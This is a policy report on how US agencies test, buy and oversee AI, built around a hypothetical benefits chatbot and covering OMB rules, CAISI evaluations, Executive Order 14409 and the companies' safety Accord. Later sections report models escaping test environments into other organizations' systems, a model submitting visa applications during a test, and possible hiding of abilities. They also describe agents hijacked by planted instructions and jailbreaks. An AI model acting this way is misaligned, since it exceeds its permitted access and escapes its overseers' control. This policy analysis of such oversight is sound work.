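Suppose a badge persuades 10,000 people to ask the chatbot about their eligibility instead of phoning the agency, and each asks one question. If the chatbot gets 5% of the answers materially wrong and the phone staff get 1% wrong, the badge causes 400 extra wrong answers. If the chatbot gets only 0.5% wrong, the same badge prevents 50 wrong answers. The results of a survey of users' trust could look equally good in both cases.

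Badges can also hurt products that don't have one. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants who rated a labeled system before an unlabeled one trusted the unlabeled system's competence less than participants who saw no label did (3.9 against 4.2), and were less willing to use it. A small company that couldn't afford certification might lose customers to a worse chatbot with a badge.

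Scharowski and colleagues point out that a missing badge can mean either that a product failed or that nobody tested it. A public list of failed assessments would reduce this ambiguity. Graded labels, such as the traffic-light labels Pfeuffer (2026) designed for an experiment, could also help because a red light can warn people away.

But warnings may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A notice that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. Warnings about flattery or its effects reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did little to reduce the influence of the system's advice. The benefits agency would probably help people more by telling them when to phone than by warning them to be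 careful.

### What to keep secret

Besides the test questions, some findings are worth keeping private. If the agency published a working method for extracting applicants' details, somebody would use it. Publishing detailed results on biological weapons could be far more dangerous. But according to *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026), companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they limit outsiders' access, and limited access makes it easier to misrepresent how well a system performs.

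An error rate reveals almost nothing about how a company built its model, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold one. For a security flaw, delaying publication of the details is often enough. The agency could announce that testers had found a leak, fix it, and publish the method they used once it no longer worked. For biological weapons, the method may have to stay secret permanently, but testers could still publish which model they tested, when, with what access, what they concluded and how confident they were. They should also disclose who decided what to leave out of the published results.

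Testers can make a secret report harder to alter unnoticed by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full text. Anyone who later reads the report can recalculate the code, and if even one word has changed, the codes won't match. Matching codes show that the text is the original, but not that its findings are correct.

Blanket secrecy is harder to justify. A pause like the one officials reportedly ordered for CAISI's model reviews in June holds back harmless findings along with dangerous ones.

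### A sound statement and a misleading one

The agency's experts found ten materially wrong answers to 500 questions. Suppose also that 30 of the questions came from people who had separated from a partner, and that the chatbot got six of those wrong. The agency could write:

> Our AI assistant is independently tested and 98% accurate, so you can trust its answers.

It could also write:

> In March we tested the March 1 version of this chatbot on 500 eligibility questions that people had typed into our website. Our benefits experts found serious mistakes in 10 answers (2%). Many of the questions were about the same rules, so our estimate is less certain than it would be with 500 unrelated questions. Allowing for that, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.3%, so we can't yet say whether the chatbot meets our limit of 2%. Six of the mistakes were among the 30 questions from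 people who had separated from a partner. Our phone staff made 12 serious mistakes on the same 500 questions, but the difference is too small to show whether the chatbot or the staff are better. We did not test answers about appeals or answers in Spanish. We paid for the test and for an outside firm to recheck 100 of the grades. We will test again when the rules or the model change.

The first statement is misleading even though the agency could defend both of its facts. An outsider did recheck some of the grades, and 490 of the 500 answers were acceptable. But the chatbot got 20% of separated people's questions wrong and less than 1% of everyone else's, so the average hides a serious problem for one group. The statement also includes no version or date, so the agency could leave it on its website after replacing the model in June.

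The second statement discloses who paid because readers may reasonably want to take the funding into account. Wan and colleagues similarly disclosed that Klyman had taken a job at Google after they finalized the index's scores.

The longer statement would suit an official at another agency, but many applicants wouldn't finish it. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed people about AI labels and found a trade-off between simplicity and complexity. Some of the people they interviewed worried that technical figures would overwhelm or bore users. The agency could publish the full test report for specialists, link to the longer statement, and put this beside the chat box:

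> This chatbot makes a serious mistake in about 2 of every 100 answers about eligibility, and more often if you have separated from your partner. If you have, or if it tells you that you don't qualify, please call us before you give up on your claim.

Some people might decide not to use the chatbot after reading this notice. That would be the right decision for an applicant whose husband moved out in March, until the agency fixes the problem.

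## Using tests when federal agencies buy and run AI

Before the benefits agency buys and uses a chatbot, it has to follow three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers how they buy it. OMB issued both on April 3, 2025, replacing memoranda from the Biden administration. In December 2025 it added M-26-04, on the truthfulness and political neutrality of language models.

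The April memoranda are meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI as well as control it. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes", and said the new policies would also increase public trust.

### What OMB requires for high-impact AI

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This is true even if a person checks the output. OMB presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and handling requests for benefits.

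An agency that uses high-impact AI has to:

- test it before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate

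OMB sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test questions. An agency could ask its chatbot 20 easy questions, write up the answers and plausibly claim to have tested it.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

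The purchasing rules in M-25-22 apply to contracts that agencies put out for bids from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

### The benefits chatbot, from purchase to shutdown

| Step | Document | Who signs or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the chatbot | Entry in the agency's AI inventory, or a written determination that a presumed high-impact use isn't one | An agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
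| Buy it | Solicitation, contract and quality assurance surveillance plan | Contracting officer |
| Test it | Test results and a risk mitigation plan | OMB names nobody |
| Assess it | AI impact assessment, with an independent reviewer's comments | The official who accepts the risk |
| Connect it to agency systems | Authorization to operate | A senior agency official |
| Monitor it | Monitoring records and an updated impact assessment | OMB names nobody, but the Chief AI Officer oversees the process |
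| Waive a requirement | Written waiver and a public summary | Chief AI Officer, who can't delegate the decision |
| Stop it | Plan for discontinuing use, and notice to the company | The agency decides, and the contracting officer deals with the company |

The agency should treat its chatbot as high-impact, although it could reasonably argue otherwise. OMB's list covers AI that helps determine an agency's own decisions, and the chatbot only explains the rules, while caseworkers still decide every claim. But if the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may never apply, and no caseworker will see the claim. OMB's definition includes significant effects on access to critical government services, and its list mentions the "ability to apply" for benefits.

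Before the agency signs a contract, OMB wants it to tell bidders, when practicable, that it plans a high-impact use. The contract has to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the company has to provide the access and time. The agency can write its 2% claim into the quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how the government will check a contractor's work. OMB encourages these plans but doesn't require them. It also encourages agencies to make companies meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, and go back to the old version if the new one fails. The benefits agency should insist on both, because the company could otherwise replace the model without asking.

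OMB tells agencies to test competing products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". The benefits agency could put the same 500 real questions to three bidders' chatbots. Under M-25-22, test data should resemble the data the system will handle in use, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. M-25-21, however, lets an agency that can't examine a model give its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. The benefits agency would do better to ask the questions itself. M-25-22 also requires contracts to prohibit training commercial AI on nonpublic agency data without the agency's consent, which gives the questions some protection once they are on the vendor's servers.

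After the purchase, the agency has to test the finished chatbot, with its own instructions and database, and write the impact assessment. The assessment covers the chatbot's purpose, data, costs and effects on people's rights, and compares its expected benefits with the agency's existing service. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the chatbot then reviews the assessment. The reviewer can point out that six of the ten serious mistakes concerned separated people, but can't block the launch. The official who accepts the risk reads the reviewer's comments and decides whether to sign.

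That official has a difficult choice, because the test couldn't show whether the chatbot met the 2% limit. The phone staff made slightly more mistakes on the same questions, so refusing the chatbot might not help applicants. The most sensible decision would be a three-month pilot in one state that sends separated people straight to the phone line. The Chief AI Officer would have to certify the pilot, and users should be able to opt out where possible. The agency could use the pilot to collect the extra questions it needs for a clearer result. OMB sets no maximum length for a pilot, so the agency should set an end date.

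The authorization to operate is a separate approval that mainly concerns information security. The number of approvals can be confusing, and the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors could have trouble working out when in a purchase to do risk and impact assessments.

Once the chatbot is live, the agency has to watch for changes in the system, its users and its data. If it bought the chatbot through the General Services Administration (GSA), a new contract clause may help. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, ahead of a formal rule. It gives a company seven days to notify the government of a material change that makes a model's output significantly less truthful or more biased, or weakens its safeguards. In those seven days, a model that answers a million eligibility questions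 a year would give nearly 400 extra materially wrong answers if its rate of such answers rose from 2% to 4%.

Under the same clause, the government can suspend use of a model at any time. M-25-21 requires the agency to stop using a model whose risks it can't control. A waiver might be justified if, for example, the phone lines failed just before a filing deadline and taking the chatbot offline for a required retest would leave applicants without help. The Chief AI Officer would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and certify every year that the waiver was still valid.

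### Truthful and politically neutral models

OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to every large language model that an agency buys, high-impact or not, except those in national security systems. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

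The order sets out two principles. A model must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and its developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a model, system or data card. An agency can also ask for details of how the developer trained the model, its hidden instructions, and the methods and results of its bias tests. OMB suggests that agencies may want this extra evidence for models that the public will use, like the one in the benefits chatbot. Contracts should make the relevant requirements material,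 so that the agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation.

OMB's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. An evaluator might ask a model for the best arguments for raising disability payments and then for the best arguments for cutting them. If the model wrote a page on the first and refused the second, that would be good evidence of bias.

Other cases are much harder. An evaluator might ask why benefit fraud is so common and then why it is so rare. If fraud is rare, a truthful model should correct the first question and answer the second. A test that rewarded equal treatment would mark this as bias, and a model trained to pass that test would become less truthful. Evaluators' own politics may also affect which topics they choose and what they count as a balanced answer. Because the rule concerns what developers intended, testers can find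 a slant in a model's answers without being able to show that anyone put it there on purpose.

Supporters see neutrality as a condition of public trust. OMB's director, Russell Vought, described the directive as "increasing trust" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The basic aim is reasonable because people who need a disability benefit can't go to another government for it, so a government model that pushed a political view on them would be worse than a commercial chatbot that did the same.

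Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts too little, since agencies need to update them only "to the extent practicable". Others doubt that anyone can apply the neutrality rule consistently. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called it unworkable "both technically and contractually", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

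GSA seems to have accepted part of this criticism. After two rounds of public comment, it removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" from its clause. Vendors now have to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government can still run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and ask for documentation tied to the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Will that the shorter version leaves less room for political abuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

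The truthfulness rule is easier to test on questions with undisputed answers, and those tests matter more to the chatbot's users. An agency could meet M-26-04's minimum requirements by collecting four items from a vendor, without learning how often the model gives wrong advice about benefits.

### What GSA and CAISI promised on USAi

In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, its service for trying out commercial models. It came with an evaluation suite that GSA said would let agencies measure performance and compare systems' strengths and limitations.

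On March 18, 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with GSA to support this work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promised methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in users' real workflows, guidelines for assessments before deployment, and tools for measuring performance afterward. GSA said CAISI would also help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that the two would produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

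These would help the benefits agency, which has to test its chatbot but has no federal instructions on how many questions to ask or how to grade the answers. There is little public sign of them so far. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reported in late October that agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said GSA was handling "most of the boring work", including acquisition and testing, so that agency teams could "rapidly turn the key". The article mentions no guidelines, checklists or test results from the partnership. CAISI may have helped GSA privately, but other agencies and the public would have no way to evaluate that work.

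Palmer makes a good case for shared work. Agencies have run separate pilots that solved the same problems repeatedly, and approvals can take months. But GSA's tests can't cover each agency's own instructions and data. If the benefits agency started using the AI system without running its own tests, it would still be violating M-25-21.

### How well agencies have complied

Agencies must list their AI uses every year, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required them to report each high-impact use individually in the 2025 inventory. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an online database built from those reports, counts 445 high-impact systems. Agencies decided that another 110 systems were not high-impact, even though they fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

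Some of these decisions are probably right. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, around the April 2026 deadline. Staff using a general office assistant to draft emails are unlikely to make decisions about anyone's rights.

Other cases look weaker. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses at all, though loans are on OMB's list. In September its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses and an AI governance board (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). In August the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). Whether it is high-impact depends on how managers use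 it. If AI ranks 400 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the AI has in effect rejected the other 380.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April deadline. The Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency were among those that had met the requirements. Others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely (FedScoop, *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*). These findings rest mostly on the agencies' own accounts, and they cover whether agencies followed the required practices, not how the systems performed.

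Outside reviewers have found problems with agencies' AI records. The Treasury's tax inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service did not consistently track how it checks data quality for high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, but the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. An agency can therefore meet its reporting duties without revealing how often a tool is wrong.

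Staffing is another weakness. The Defense Department reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found in October that the department's office overseeing responsible AI faced workforce and collaboration problems. An Agriculture Department technology official said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If that applies to any high-impact uses, the department will struggle to provide the human oversight that OMB requires regardless of the model's accuracy.

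### Whether federal purchasing can change the market

Supporters of using federal purchasing to influence companies hope that those companies will adopt the government's tests for all their customers. The government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating anyone else, and a company that has paid for a test has little reason to hide a good result from other buyers.

Using federal purchasing to raise safety standards has worked before, at least in part. In 1964 Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the cars that the government bought. Carmakers often found it simpler to change a whole model line than to build safer cars only for federal buyers. The purchasing rules helped show what was practical, but a law was needed to cover every manufacturer. When Congress made safety standards compulsory for all new cars in 1966, regulators could start from GSA's standards.

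Federal testing requirements would probably help other buyers most when they apply to the underlying AI models, because a company often sells the same model to many customers. If GSA required every language model on USAi to take the same test of factual accuracy, a company that improved its model to pass would probably improve it for hospitals and banks too. Tests of finished systems would help other buyers less. A pharmacy chain would learn almost nothing from the benefits chatbot's error rate, though it could copy the way the agency chose and graded its questions.

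The current rules make little use of the federal government's buying power to influence AI companies. Many developers already publish the use policies and model cards that M-26-04 requires, so the requirement changes little. Agencies also set their own tests and pass marks, so companies have no single federal standard to aim for.

The government's bargaining power has limits too. An agency that needs one of a handful of frontier models can't easily threaten to buy elsewhere. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's summer draft, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. GSA then softened several terms. Some of the changes made the clause clearer and fairer, but they also show that large suppliers can influence the conditions of sale. The Alliance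 for Digital Innovation, a trade association, warned that parts of the final version could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

Secrecy may be the biggest obstacle. Under M-25-22, contracts can't stop agencies from sharing a vendor's test results internally, but OMB doesn't require anyone to publish them. OMB also told GSA to build an online collection of purchasing tools and advice, but it is open only to the executive branch. The public therefore pays for tests that other buyers can't use. GSA has reserved the right to run automated assessments of the models it buys. If it published the scores, methods and model versions, a pharmacy chain choosing an AI assistant could read them for free.

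## Federal testing of the most capable models before release

GSA can assess a model once a company offers it to the government, but by then millions of people may already be using it. Federal officials also want to know frontier models' capabilities before release. Three current arrangements concern pre-release testing, and all depend on the companies' consent.

| | CAISI's agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | The Accord |
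|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any developer that volunteers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
| Who checks | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Agencies led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency | The companies and auditors they hire |
| Subject | National security risks | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | The companies' own controls |
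| What the public can read | Announcements and a few results | The order, but not the framework | The Accord itself |

None of them would replace the benefits agency's own 2% test. They concern dangers in the underlying model, and a model that can't help hackers can still give bad advice about a disability benefit.

### What the agreements give CAISI

In August 2024 the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's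 instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISI often gets versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose such a version completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the public version completes 5%. A tester who saw only the public version would think it fairly safe and would not know that its safety depends almost entirely on nobody finding a way around the refusals.

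The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A tester checking whether a model could hack a power station may want to use software flaws known only to the NSA, and a detailed question about nerve agents can itself be dangerous.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a lot for such a small center, but the total includes tests done after release and does not show how thorough the evaluations were.

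If CAISI finds a problem, the company decides what to do about it. This can work well. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix them because its own customers were at risk. Voluntary cooperation would be much harder if a finding called for delaying a flagship model by three months.

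### An evaluation that CAISI published

The same month, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

CAISI tested security in two main ways. It sent the models openly malicious requests, worded using a common jailbreaking technique to get around refusals. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In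 the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI found that one of the American models was on average 35% cheaper than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI found that DeepSeek underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

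The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be due to chance, but it measures how often one technique worked, not how much harm the answers could have done. The twelvefold ratio is harder to interpret without the underlying rates. It would be the same for an agent that obeys 12% of malicious instructions when its rival obeys 1%, which is worrying, and for one that obeys 60% when its rival obeys 5%, which would make it unusable.

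CAISI's job includes helping American AI sell abroad, so readers have some reason to be wary when it criticizes a Chinese competitor. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can check CAISI's results on public benchmarks by downloading the same models and repeating the tests.

Published results on unreleased American models are much rarer. One example is a December 2024 report by the center and its British counterpart on a version of OpenAI's o1 that they had tested before release. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models they tried. That difference of four challenges could be luck, but readers could judge the result for themselves. The three more recent CAISI evaluations that the Wilson Center cited this August were all of Chinese models.

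### Executive Order 14409, step by step

When CAISI announced its May agreements, the administration was already considering an order on testing models before release. President Trump signed it on June 2, and the text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns protecting government computers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that would go roughly like this:

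1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies assess the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is over the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
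4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The 30-day period ends when other trusted partners get the model, although it is often assumed to end at public release. The public may therefore have to wait considerably longer than 30 days. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for one afternoon would still be within the limit.

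The order leaves the threshold to the agencies, and any threshold will produce close calls. If the threshold were solving half of 40 hacking challenges, a model that solved 18, as o1 did, would not be covered. Yet its true success rate on similar challenges could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. The result would also depend on how much time and computing power the testers gave the model. For a model close to the threshold, it would be safer to offer the review anyway.

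Three officials run the process: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the director of the NSA), and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. The order never mentions CAISI, even though CAISI has tested models before release. NIST isn't among the bodies that the NSA director must consult about the threshold, though the director may consult others in the Defense Department.

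The NSA is a sensible choice for cyberattacks, since few organizations know as much about them. But section 3 covers only cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine it.

The NSA may also want to use the models it reviews. The Congressional Research Service notes that three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that told agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Officials who want a powerful hacking model for their own work may be very good at measuring its abilities but less eager to recommend withholding it.

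### No license, and no duty to take part

The end of Section 3 says that the section may not be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Supporters of this clause can reasonably argue that a license would let officials delay a good model for bad reasons, such as a grudge against the company, and that this would also delay defenders' access to it. The clause limits only what agencies can do under this part of the order, so Congress could still pass a law requiring a license.

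According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. The order also provides no new funding. As the government collects more details of unreleased models in one place, that place becomes a more attractive target for spies.

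The line between voluntary and compulsory is less clear in practice than the order suggests. The same analysts mention that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A competitor that saw this may decide it is wiser to volunteer. That could make the framework more effective than its text implies, but companies would then be responding to a power with no written limits.

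### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. It did not release the document, identify the tests involved or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

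Five weeks later, a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had been able to preview it, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. On September 10, CBS News found that the White House had still not released it. No public version seems to have appeared as of early December.

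Leaving out open-source developers is unfair and bad for security. If a company finds a serious danger in a model that runs on its own servers, it can switch the model off. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Review before release therefore matters most for open models, and their developers can't prepare for a review whose rules they haven't seen.

### The Accord's four commitments

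A model can also do harm before its release, while the company is still testing it. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A government review in the last month before release would come too late to prevent such incidents.

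The Accord, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, partly fills that gap because it covers training as well as deployment. It calls for four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
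- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks have used a similar structure for years, with one group managing risks, another checking the first, and auditors reporting to the board. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for millions of contractor chats. The structure suits failures of this kind because auditors can check whether a filter is on without new methods of evaluating AI. It helps much less with questions such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, which an auditor may have no good way to answer.

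News reports have given "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" many names, which can make it sound like several agreements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here just means AI. Trump compared the accord to "a constitution", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also called it a compact and a one-page pact. Mascellino counted two pages by including the signature page. A Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it a "nonbinding accord" and an "AI pledge". Early reports list xAI among the signers, while December reports list SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. The framework under Executive Order 14409, however, is a separate document.

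### The deadlines of December 3

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out what the companies agreed to:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
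| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

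The order of these steps is odd. Companies must hire an auditor a month before the standards are due, so the auditor may have little to check at first. The board committee must meet by January 31, the day the standards are due, so it could be reviewing compliance with rules issued the same day, before any audit has taken place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies set their own standards. They agreed in September to meet regularly and develop common ones, but for January they promised only "minimum internal standards", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Six companies could therefore adopt six different standards and all meet the deadline. An auditor could also find that a company fully complied with its standards even if those standards were weak.

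Nobody has specified what would qualify an auditor, which was Desai's complaint about the Accord. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but under the December statement the companies will hire one "to monitor model safety". A firm that helped with the monitoring and then assessed it would be judging its own work.

The commitments don't include publishing anything. The auditors report to the board committee, and a company could keep every report private.

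The Accord has no penalties either. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". It is hard to see how they could do that without access to one another's audits. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported. Trump had also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

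Existing law may give the promises a little more force than this suggests. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public promise. Shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, and a written audit report would make it harder for directors to say they didn't know. Both routes are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

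The administration has sometimes gone further than the Accord. In October the task force told companies to report any rogue behavior by their models and fix it immediately, after an Anthropic model, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The December deadlines fit Amodei's description better. They are progress on a document that had no dates, and by February outsiders should at least be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

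### Pressure on CAISI's independence

The Accord makes companies responsible for checking themselves, so it matters more whether the government's own testers can speak freely. In June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials reportedly ordered a pause in CAISI's public reports. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected that month in a letter to White House officials Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd argued that public findings help other researchers and let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential and that foreign theft of technology was a real danger, and asked only that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible".

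Cairncross and Kratsios were apparently already helping to run the center. According to Reuters, a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited them around April to manage it jointly. The three CAISSI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House in October would report to the two men.

The White House official who blamed poor coordination also wanted the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This reasoning is plausible because three agencies lead the framework, the Commerce Department houses the testers, and the White House sets the policy, so a finding about a dangerous model could easily stall before anyone acts on it. CAISI has also had no guarantee that anyone would listen to its advice, and officials who work near the President may be heard more easily.

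But a tester's superiors can have reasons to dislike a result. This White House wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and some of those companies' executives are its political allies. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. If CAISI privately cleared an OpenAI model, many people would wonder whether politics had influenced the decision, even though these ties are not evidence that anyone has changed a test result.

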